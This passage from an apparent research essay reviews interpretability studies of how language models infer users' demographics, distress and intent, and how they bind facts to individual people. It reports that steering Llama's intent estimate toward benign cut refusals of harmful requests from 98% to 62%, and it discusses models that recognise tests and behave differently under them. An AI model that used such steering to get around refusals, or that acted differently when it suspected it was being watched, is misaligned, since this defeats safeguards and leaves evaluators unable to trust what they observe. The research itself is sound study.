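Chen's team also changed the attributes by steering. The word counter offers no comparison here, because word counts can't be added to a model's activations. For each attribute, the team wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. Llama answered each question twice while they pushed its activations along the control probes' directions towards opposite categories, for example "adolescent" and "older adult". GPT-4 then tried to match the two answers to the two kinds of user, and was right 93–100% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The control probes steered better than the reading probes, which scored 80–93%, even though every control probe had been worse than counting words at detecting its attribute.

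The steering results show that pushing Llama's activations in certain directions adapts its answers to a type of person, but it is less clear that these directions represent the user. When a user asked about getting to Hawaii, the unsteered chatbot suggested direct and connecting flights. When steered towards low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights. A travel agent who thought a customer was short of money would recommend the cheaper ticket, but wouldn't deny that the other one existed. The steering may have made the answer resemble texts about budget travel, whether or not it also changed the model's idea of the user.

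Asking the model about someone else would help to show whether the direction represents the user or affects everyone in the text. Suppose researchers steer the model towards "older adult" and the user asks for a birthday present for a fifteen-year-old nephew. If the model suggests presents suitable for a pensioner, the direction affects everyone in the text. If it still suggests presents for a teenager but explains at greater length what a games console does, the direction is at least roughly about the user.

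### Filling in what users don't say

Users invented by a language model reveal their attributes partly through stereotypes, because the model relies on stereotypes to write them. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) made this criticism of Chen's data in *Reading Between the Prompts*. They instead built 14,000 conversations from templates, so they controlled every word the user wrote. Each user introduces themselves in one line, then asks for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits over six rounds. The introduction may state an attribute ("I am a 16-year-old") or say nothing personal. The items the user mentions may be neutral, such as bread, or stereotypical of some group, such as miso soup.

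The team trained its probes only on the introductions, with "no information" as an extra category, and then applied them to the rest of the conversation. This makes the test much harder to pass by counting words, because a word-counting classifier trained the same way would never have seen "miso soup" and could not use it to make a prediction. Static word vectors might do better, since "miso" presumably lies closer to "Asian" than to "Hispanic".

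In Google's Gemma 2 9B, the probe labelled the user Asian in 98.8% of conversations full of stereotypically Asian items, compared with 7.4% of neutral ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and zero. When the user asked "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. But when a user in one of the stereotypically Asian conversations asked Llama for a story about attending a festival "from my culture", it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

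The guesses sometimes contradicted what the user had said. Some users stated one gender or race at the start and then mentioned things associated with another. For several of these combinations, the probe on Gemma classified the user as the stereotyped group 56–74% of the time and as the stated group only 24–39% of the time. Llama was less affected, but for some users the probe still got the user's gender wrong in up to 39% of conversations.

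The probe may be detecting that a conversation is about Asian food rather than that the user is Asian. Its training sentences mentioned nobody but the user, so it never had to learn to distinguish the user's race from someone else's. Adding users who say that their *flatmate* lives on miso soup would test this. The festival story is better evidence of an inference about the user, because the model treats the culture as the user's own. However, the user asked for a story about "my culture", so the model had to choose one, and the soup was the only hint.

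Steering corrected some of the errors. Pushing the activations towards the group that the user had stated made that group the most likely answer in more than 77% of conversations for every model. When the user had not stated a group, the researchers pushed towards "no information", but the models' answers to indirect questions then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

### Real people talking about coffee

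Real users don't usually write in stereotypical ways. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used two collections of conversations between language models and paid participants who had described themselves in a questionnaire. One collection, PRISM, has 8,011 conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries. The researchers asked Kimi K2.6, a large recent model, to infer each PRISM participant's demographic groups from one conversation. The table compares its scores (roughly, the percentage of conversations it labelled correctly) with those of a rule that always picks the most common group.

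| Attribute | Kimi K2.6 | Always the commonest group |
|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |

Kimi beat the rule only on English proficiency and gender. It also overpredicted the most common groups, such as men, people aged 18–34 and native speakers.

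A model may encode information that doesn't appear in its answers, so the team also trained probes on two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. In some of the later layers, the probes did slightly better than random guessing and always picking the most common group for nearly every attribute. Their best scores were around 40 out of 100 when choosing among all the groups and around 70 when choosing between two equally common ones. They did best on English proficiency, which a writer's spelling and grammar reveal directly. Neither baseline uses the text, so word counts might explain the probes' small lead.

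The low scores are as hard to interpret as Chen's high ones, for the opposite reason. In Chen's conversations, the words gave the answer away, so even a simple baseline could come close to the highest achievable score. Here the highest achievable score is probably low. Perhaps nobody could tell from a request for a good café in Pondicherry whether the writer is married, so a probe that fails to predict marital status from it may have missed very little information.

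The same study measured how much these attributes affect advice. The researchers added questions about salaries, benefits, law, politics and health to the end of each conversation. In domains other than salary, groups differed by at most two answers out of 50. What the earlier conversation had been about mattered more. The average gap between the salaries that Gemma recommended to two users was:

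| | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,677 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic added between $173 and $194 to the gap, while changing the social group added between $4 and $25. Topic and social group aren't independent, because people in different groups choose to talk about different things. Younger participants, for example, were more likely to discuss looking for a job, and conversations about job searches led to lower salary recommendations.

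The medical questions are the closest of these to Ruth's case. In one, a user has had trouble staying asleep for several days and asks whether to treat it at home or see a doctor. The models were more likely to advise seeing a doctor if the earlier conversation had been about pets or an adventurous holiday, and less likely if it had been about creative writing or relationships. A holiday could conceivably be relevant because of jet lag or malaria, but a pet hardly is. If the advice came from a representation of this person's sleep, the earlier topic should make almost no difference.

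### The model's own guess

Except for the steering experiments, these studies compare a probe's answer with the truth about the user or a label standing in for it. But a model's view of someone can be definite and mistaken, as in the case of the man who kept getting dresses. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore used the model's own guesses as the target in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*. They gave three models about 58,000 conversations, a little under half of them real chats and the rest prompts designed to make a model misbehave, and had the models answer multiple-choice questions about each user. The questions covered 13 attributes, including gender, continent, income, emotional state and intent.

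They then tried to compress whatever produces these guesses into 128 numbers. One copy of the model reads the conversation, and a learned matrix *A* reduces its activation *h* from 4,096 numbers to 128. A second copy sees only the question about the user. A matrix *B* adds the 128 numbers to that copy's activation *h*′:

new *h*′ = *h*′ + *B*(*A h*)

Training adjusts *A* and *B* until the second copy, which has never seen the conversation, gives the same answers as a copy that has.

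Linear probes recovered most of the model's guesses from the 128 numbers. The researchers also trained probes in the usual way, on conversations that begin with an explicit cue about the user. These probes scored 0.98–0.99 on more conversations of that kind, but 0.39–0.43 on the model's guesses in natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on those guesses. So explicit cues seem to produce a different pattern from the one that builds up during an ordinary chat, which is a reason to distrust both positive and negative results from invented users.

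Writing to the 128 numbers changed the guesses too. In Llama 3.1 8B, it flipped 78% of the targeted answers, compared with 21% for ordinary steering and 13% for a random push. But it also flipped 37% of the answers about the other twelve attributes, so changing the model's guess about a user's gender, for example, may change its guesses about their income and politics. The researchers had trained *B* to alter answers to exactly these questions, so the 78% is less surprising than it looks.

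The questions also forced the models to guess, since the one about continent listed six continents and had no "can't tell" option. With so little information, the models defaulted to a user who was male, European, middle-income, apolitical and emotionally neutral. They were highly confident only that he meant no harm. Because the models had to choose, their answers don't necessarily reflect assumptions they were already making.

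The most convincing result concerns behaviour that wasn't part of the training. When Llama 3.1 8B received harmful requests, shifting its estimate of the user's intent from hostile to benign reduced its refusals from 98% to 62%, even though the wording of the requests stayed the same. Random pushes and changes to its estimate of the user's gender had much smaller effects. By the third of the four tests, this is good evidence that the model uses a pattern connected with intent.

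It is less clear whether the pattern concerns the *user*. The directions for intent, trust in AI, tolerance of AI errors and hostile style were almost the same (average cosine 0.91), so these four of the 13 attributes seem to be one. Their shared direction may mean something like "this message is an attack", which describes the text rather than the person who wrote it. Researchers could test this by comparing a friendly user who asks a worrying question for a good reason with a hostile user who asks something harmless.

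A model's activations can separate descriptions of users into groups that don't reflect the users' actual tastes. In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026), a study of a recommendation system, a model's activations sorted written user profiles into clear groups, and editing a profile moved it smoothly from one region to another. But the activations had sorted the profiles by their vocabulary. When the researchers labelled 1,500 users by the genre they had actually reviewed most (romance, crime or action), the groups matched the labels no better than chance.

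### Where the user is and how the user is doing

Nearly everything on these lists is a social category, such as gender, class, religion or politics. Researchers had good reason to choose these categories, since they worry about discrimination and privacy. Chen's participants asked for a personal exercise plan, but the display had no entry for physical problems such as a bad knee, which matters more to an exercise plan than a doctorate.

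These studies cover location only in broad terms, which would not be enough to find a user in an emergency. Holmov's team asked the models for a continent. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes an attempt to trace the neurons behind a model's guess at a user's country of origin, gender, occupation and religion. The user states one fact about themselves and asks for the summary box of an imaginary Wikipedia article about them, so the model has to fill in the rest. The paper calls this set-up relatively contrived and leaves further work on the circuit for later.

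The closest work on how models infer a user's condition is about distress. In *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation*, Star, Aquilina and Lin (2026) cut 472 Reddit posts by people looking for support into short fragments and sent them to Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B one message at a time. After each message, a linear probe estimated whether the model registered no distress, mild distress or something worse. The probe was trained on labels from another language model that had read similar conversations, so it predicts what that model would conclude from the text. Star and colleagues hope that it recovers what the chatbot itself represents, but the labels alone can't guarantee this. The probe scored about 0.76 on conversations left out of its training.

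As estimated distress rose, both models did less teaching (giving facts, skills or explanations). Validation, telling people that their feelings make sense, seemed to increase, but this depended on the model and on labels that even human annotators rarely agreed about. The researchers observed the models without steering them, so distress may not have caused the shift. The later fragments of a post might sound more upset and also leave less to explain. If distress does cause the shift, it would serve Ruth's sibling badly, because a frightened person whose sister has taken an overdose needs facts, including that feeling fine on the first day doesn't mean she is safe.

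Distress is a state of mind, and no published study appears to have trained a probe to tell whether a user is ill, injured, pregnant or in danger, where they are at that moment, or whether anyone is with them. The closest work is on pain and fear, but the pain direction didn't detect users' own injuries and the fear vectors aren't specific to bodies.

The 2025 templates could fill the gap with little alteration. Some users would open with "I broke my wrist this morning" and others with "I broke my record this morning", and both would then chat about bread and films for six rounds before asking for a recipe. If the model still represents the injury, it should avoid recipes that need kneading. Researchers could then look for the pattern that carries the injury through the conversation, and remove it to see whether the model starts suggesting those recipes.

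### Real users and staged ones

A developer who wants to know how a chatbot handles an overdose might send it the message about Ruth. The sender would then be an employee or a program, and Ruth, the flat and the sibling would be invented. Developers have reported that their models sometimes write in their reasoning that a conversation looks like a test, and researchers have found activation patterns that accompany such suspicions. A model that responds less carefully when it suspects a test could mistake a message about a real woman for one. If it takes more care when it suspects a test, the developer learns little about how it treats real users.

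The teams that probed for user attributes did not set out to study this, and most of their users were staged to some degree. GPT-3.5 and Llama played Chen's users, the users with the miso soup came from templates, and the Reddit users in the distress study wrote their posts long before any chatbot answered them. Holmov's mixture of real chats and purpose-built attacks comes closest to comparing real users with staged ones. The chats and attacks differ in style as well as purpose, so the direction from hostile to benign intent may partly separate constructed prompts from ordinary conversation. The researchers don't interpret it that way, but their data can't rule it out.

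Suspicion of a test is a judgment about the setting, since a tester is as physical and alive as any other user. A real emergency can also look staged if the message is unusually tidy or complete. Invented conversations carry traces of whoever wrote them, and Garg's classifier lost accuracy on conversations written by a different model. A probe for staging may therefore detect prose style rather than staging, the same wording problem that affects probes for gender and class.

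To show that a model represents the *person* as real or invented, researchers would have to vary this independently of whether the conversation is a test or ordinary use. Famous names raised a similar difficulty, because being real had to be separated from being familiar. Researchers could compare a tester who truthfully describes her own headache with a genuine user who wants help with a scene in which a character has one. The headache is real in the test and fictional in the ordinary use. A pattern that follows the setting would mark the tester's conversation as a test, whereas a pattern that follows the person would distinguish her headache from the character's. None of the user-model studies makes this comparison, so their results don't show that a model represents the person addressing it separately from the kind of conversation it is in.

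## Are a person's identity, place and condition joined in one representation?

Suppose Ruth, who has taken the overdose, is 52 and in Leeds, and her daughter Amy is 19 and asleep in York. Perfect probes for age, location and danger would detect two ages, two cities and one emergency, but someone with only those results could not tell whether to send the ambulance to Leeds or York.

The model has to link the right properties to Ruth, and when something happens to her, it has to change the right ones together. If she loses consciousness, she can no longer open the door or say how many tablets she took, but she is still 52 and still in Leeds. All of this has to be available to whatever part of the model produces the advice.

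Even without the problem of linking, probes that are good at single facts are less reliable at getting several facts right at once. If five probes are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all five are right only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) probed the older model T5 for the state of things that a text describes, and counted a text as correct only if every fact was right. By that measure, 14.3% of the texts about the contents of beakers and 53.8% of those from a text-based game were correct. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022), a thesis, reported that probes had shown that models track such states to some extent, but that the models' own predictions suggested they either didn't capture the states or didn't use them.

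### A tag for each person

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave the best-known account of how models link properties to individuals. They gave LLaMA-30B passages that place two people in the capitals of two countries, for instance Alice in that of France and Bob in that of Thailand, and asked which city one of the two lives in. They proposed that the model marks a name and its country with the same abstract tag, a *binding ID*, and answers by finding the country whose tag matches the name's. In symbols,

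activation at "Alice" = *f*(Alice) + *b*₁

activation at "France" = *g*(France) + *c*₁

where *f* and *g* depend only on the word, and *b*₁ and *c*₁ only on belonging to the first pair.

To test this, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging activations over many passages, which cancelled out the effects of particular names. They then used that difference to swap the tags on the two names. Accuracy on questions about the two people fell from 0.99 and 1.00 to 0.00 and 0.01. Guessing would have produced some correct answers, so the model must have been giving each person the other's city. When they also swapped the tags on the countries, accuracy returned to 0.97 and 0.99. Random changes had almost no effect.

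This is very clear evidence that a model uses a link between a person and a fact. But the tag only marks which fact goes with which person, and describes neither. Feng and Steinhardt found such tags in every sufficiently large model from the two families they tested, and tags from one task worked in others with different content. A model could link Ruth to Leeds in the same way as it links a square to the colour green. Representing a person requires binding, but binding isn't specific to people.

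Models also use more than one mechanism to make these links. Feng and Steinhardt found one question-answering task in which the models linked things differently. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) showed that in longer lists, models rely on position mostly for the first and last items, and more on two other mechanisms for the middle ones. So a message about a car crash with five passengers might test a model in a way that a message about two sisters doesn't.

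### Three facts about each of two people

*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) comes closest to testing several properties of one person. Each passage in the study describes two people and gives each a name, a country, a job and a favourite food. The researchers trained a linear probe for each of these four attributes on activations from Tulu-2-13B, a chat model based on Llama 2. The probes detect "Carol", "Italy" and "secretary" in a passage, but they don't show whether Carol is the secretary.

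To work out which facts belong to which person, the researchers looked for the part of the activations that holds the tags linking them. They erased the tags from a passage with two people and one fact about each, then searched for changes to the activations that made the model link each person to their fact again. Changing 50 of the 5,120 dimensions was enough. Two activations with similar values in these dimensions probably belong to the same person, so the researchers matched each country, job and food to the name with the most similar values.

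They fitted everything on simple templates. GPT-3.5 then rewrote the passages as short stories and translated the stories into Spanish.

| Passages | Probes: all six facts right | Probes: average overlap with the true facts | Asking the model: all six facts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97% | 0.99 | 100% |
| Stories | 55% | 0.90 | 93% |
| Stories in Spanish | 26% | 0.78 | 40% |

The overlap is the number of facts that appear in both lists, divided by the number that appear in either. When the researchers replaced the fifty dimensions with random ones, the probes got no passage completely right and the overlap fell to about a third. Attaching half the facts to the wrong person would give an overlap of a third, since three of the nine distinct facts would appear in both lists.

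Most of the errors in the stories were probably not linking errors. The probes for names, foods, countries and jobs found the right words in 99%, 85%, 92% and 88% of stories. If those errors were independent, all four probes would be right in about 68% of stories, so misread words would account for about 32 of the 45 percentage points by which the probes fell short of 100%.

A simpler rule that assigns every fact to the most recently mentioned name could produce some of this grouping, though. The researchers tested a sentence where that rule fails, in which Greg and Laura live in Peru and Italy "respectively", and the activations still grouped by person. With three people the method became unreliable and didn't clearly separate the second from the third. The researchers also found that the fifty dimensions partly reflect word order.

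The probes also stayed at 98% after the model was instructed to "Always answer the opposite", while the model's own answers were completely right for 7% of the template passages. In this setting, the model still represented the correct facts about Carol even when it gave wrong answers.

Feng and colleagues derived the fifty dimensions from passages with only one fact about each person, yet the same dimensions linked people to countries, jobs and foods. This suggests that one tag per person joins several kinds of fact, as a representation of Ruth would need to do. But all three facts are fixed labels. Nobody in these stories moves house, falls ill or dies, and a person's country doesn't affect her job. No published study appears to have tested whether a model joins a person's identity and location to a bodily condition, such as injury or illness, or to her death.

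### Two people on one token

*Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) tests whether a model's activations still hold information about one character after the text moves on to another. Bogdan and Lindsey wrote 10,000 prompts that each describe eight characters in turn, with four sentences per character that imply one of 15 traits, such as calm or brave. They recorded the activation in Qwen3-32B at the full stop of every sentence and tried to predict from it the traits of all the characters described so far.

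An ordinary probe assumes that "calm" has the same pattern wherever it occurs. Bogdan and Lindsey let the pattern take several forms, which they call slots. For each character and position,

prediction = softmax(α₁**z**₁ + α₂**z**₂ + … )

where **z**₁ holds the scores that the first slot's probe gives to the 15 traits, α₁ is the learned weight on that slot for this character at this position, and softmax turns the totals into probabilities. With one slot, the method was right 30% of the time, averaged over all characters and positions. With two it was right 47% of the time and with four 56%. Guessing would get about 7%.

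One slot held the trait of the character the text was currently describing, and another held the trait of the previous character. The two slots use almost unrelated directions (the correlation between their weights is 0.11). Traits of earlier characters were much harder to read, except those of the first character.

This makes any probe for a person's condition harder to interpret. If a danger probe responds during a sentence about Amy, it may be detecting information about Ruth that the model has carried over. Bogdan and Lindsey point out that dictionary features have the same problem, because researchers label them from the text around the point where they are active.

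Bogdan and Lindsey then tested what the model uses the carried-over information for. Given a list such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool. Carol is funny", they changed the information about Alice in the activations on Bob's sentence and checked whether the model's answers changed.

| Question | Does the information about Alice on Bob's sentence affect the answer? |
|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | Yes |
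| Do any neighbours in the list have opposite traits? | Yes |
| Is anyone in the list tall? | Almost no effect |
| What is the tall character called? | No |

For the last two questions, the model uses Alice's own sentence. A probe can read Alice's height from Bob's sentence, and the model could in principle do the same, but it doesn't. The model therefore uses this information for one kind of question but not for another. If an experiment finds that a pattern has no effect on a direct question ("Who is in danger?"), the model might still use that pattern to answer questions about how two people relate to each other.

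These lists are small and artificial, the traits mostly concern personality, and the detailed tests used one model. But the study gives some evidence that the limit matters outside this set-up. Bogdan and Lindsey gave a range of models 400 prompts built from sentences like "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks", and asked who prepares or consumes what. A model that processes the sentence in order has to link the single word "food" to both Alice and Bob.

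Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance, and much larger models from several developers regularly made mistakes. Even a score of 75% isn't evidence of success, because a model could reach it by keeping track of one of the two links and guessing the other. When the researchers put each fact in its own sentence, most models were almost perfect. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro did well on the difficult version, but outside researchers can't examine their internals to see how. Models that write out their reasoning may avoid the problem by restating the facts one at a time, but the study didn't test this.

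People do write like this in a hurry. "Ruth swallowed and Amy hid the tablets" has the same structure, and someone who confuses who swallowed the tablets with who hid them will treat the wrong woman.

### When the facts change

The facts so far have been fixed from the start. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* uses texts in which the contents of boxes change, and each text ends with a question about one box. A reader might keep a list of what is in every box and update it with each sentence.

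The models don't seem to keep a running record of where every object is. At the last word before the answer, probes on CodeLlama-13B identified the location of every mentioned object less than 30% of the time, against about 12% for guessing. Probes that only tested whether an object was in the box the question was about were right nearly 90% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The researchers also found no sign that the model worked through the changes in order, with the box's earlier contents in lower layers and its later contents in higher ones. The model seems to gather the relevant sentences all at once when the question makes clear what is needed.

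When an object is removed from a box, the model tags the object, which makes the model less likely to name it afterwards. Probes found the removal information on both the object and the box number, but only erasing the tag on the object changed the answer. So the tag shows that the object was removed, but not from which box. In the original test this makes no difference, because each object appears only once. The researchers predicted where it would cause errors and wrote 300 texts for each case. The table shows how often the models wrongly treated an object as gone.

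| What happens in the text | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes the hat from a box that never contained it | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes each contain a pill, and the text removes one pill | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes the peach, then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag recovered the missing object in 59–74% of the first two kinds of failure. It helped less with the peach, probably because the model also has to get the order of events right.

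All of this concerns boxes, so applying it to people is an inference. If models treat people the same way, they don't keep an updated record of Ruth's current condition or location as they read. The second case in the table is like a hospital ward with two patients called Tom, one of whom goes home. A model that tags "Tom" as gone could lose track of the other one. The peach case is like a patient who collapses and recovers, which the larger model might handle well.

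Death fits the analogy least. A hat that someone has taken out of a box is no longer there, but a woman who has died still has a daughter, a home address and a cause of death. If her daughter is called Amy, a tag that only made the model less likely to mention the woman would lead it to answer "Who is Amy's mother?" incorrectly. The model has to stop attributing some properties to her, such as feeling fine, and keep the others. Texts about people also describe death and recovery far more often than texts about boxes describe removal, so models may have learned a better mechanism for people. Researchers could test this by giving a model a text about an illness, then asking about both the properties that should change and those that should stay the same.

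### Ana and Maria

A small example shows what a proper test of binding would involve. Take the sentence

"Ana swallowed the tablets and Maria called the ambulance"

and its copy with the names swapped. The task is to say whether Ana is the one in danger. Since averaging static word vectors discards word order, both sentences get exactly the same average. A predictor that uses it must therefore give the same answer for both sentences, and it will be right about one and wrong about the other, so its accuracy is exactly 50%. The graded danger scenarios with Tylenol couldn't test this, since only one person in them had taken anything.

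Other baselines do much better. A predictor that counts pairs of neighbouring words will learn from the examples that "Ana swallowed" means danger for Ana, so the test needs names that the training examples don't contain. The predictor can still learn that whoever comes just before "swallowed" is in danger, so the test also needs new verbs, and preferably new kinds of harm. For example, the probe could be trained on overdoses and tested on "Leah fell through the ice and Nora fetched a rope". The person in danger still comes first in all these sentences, so choosing the first name would score 100%. Half of the sentences should therefore mention the rescuer first, and some should use other constructions, such as "Ana was found unconscious by Maria", in which the words next to each name don't show who needs help.

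*A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much these precautions matter. Its sentences describe one person doing something to another, as when a doctor treats a nurse, and vary the order and construction in the same way. At the end of the sentence, linear probes on three recent models could tell who did it with 98–99% accuracy. But when the researchers tested the probes on a pair left out of training, such as the driver and the passenger, accuracy fell to 28%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. They attribute the below-chance result to how they set up the probes. Probes applied at the name itself, rather than at the end of the sentence, reached 59–64% on new pairs. Without the tests on new pairs, the near-perfect accuracy would have looked like evidence that the models represent who did what to whom.

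The result also depends on which word's activation the probe reads. Information flows only forwards through the text, so when "Ana" is the first word, its activation can't contain anything about the tablets. One remedy is to end every text with the same words, such as "A neighbour has just asked about Ana", and read the activation at the last "Ana". Since models seem to gather facts only when the task requires them, it would be worth comparing this ending with one that asks whether Ana needs help. The four tests would then give the following results.

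| Test | Result that would pass it |
|---|---|
| Decodable | A probe at the last "Ana" can tell whether she swallowed the tablets or called the ambulance. |
| Decodable beyond the wording | The probe still works for new names, harms and constructions, and beats the baselines that use word order. |
| Used | Exchanging the tags of Ana and Maria makes the model direct the paramedics to Maria. |
| Bound to one individual | Each woman's age, city and condition are decodable as hers, and all three move together when the tags change places. |

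The intervention in the third row can follow Feng and colleagues. Let *P* be the matrix that keeps only the part of an activation in the tag dimensions, and *I* the one that keeps everything. At each layer,

new Ana = (*I* − *P*) · Ana + *P* · Maria

new Maria = (*I* − *P*) · Maria + *P* · Ana

so each name keeps its own content and receives the other's tag. Researchers should fit *P* on one set of names and use it on another. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) does this in its own tag experiment, where the names in the test questions are new.

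After the swap, asking "Who swallowed the tablets?" would show that the link in the sentence had changed. Questions that the text doesn't answer directly are a better test. The model should now also name Maria when asked who shouldn't be left alone, and Ana when asked who can let the paramedics in. If only the answer about the tablets changes, the swap has exchanged two items in a sentence but not the two people's conditions.

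The intervention also needs a stricter control than a random push. Dawlah and colleagues tried to steer who counted as the doer, using a small part of the activation in which each direction is tied to a word the model might produce. The push changed the model's answers, but it affected the roles no more than a push along the direction for someone who wasn't in the sentence. A separate check on their editing method failed in all three models, so the edits may have been too weak. Removing the most active directions in that part had a clear effect in one model, Gemma-3-27B-IT, where accuracy on who did what fell from 99% to 74%. In this experiment, most of the information about roles lay outside this word-linked part of the activation.

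For the fourth test, the text would add, for instance, that Ana is seventy and lives in Leeds, while Maria is nineteen and lives in York. If one tag joins everything about a person, exchanging the tags should change the model's answers so that they describe Maria as poisoned, seventy and living in Leeds. A second intervention would leave the tags alone and replace only the activation at "tablets" with the one from a sentence in which Ana swallowed mints. The answers should still give the same age and city for Ana, but they should no longer state that she needs an ambulance, that she shouldn't drive, or that someone should stay with her tonight. If those three answers changed one at a time, or only when the question repeated the word "tablets", the model would be storing separate facts linked only by her name.
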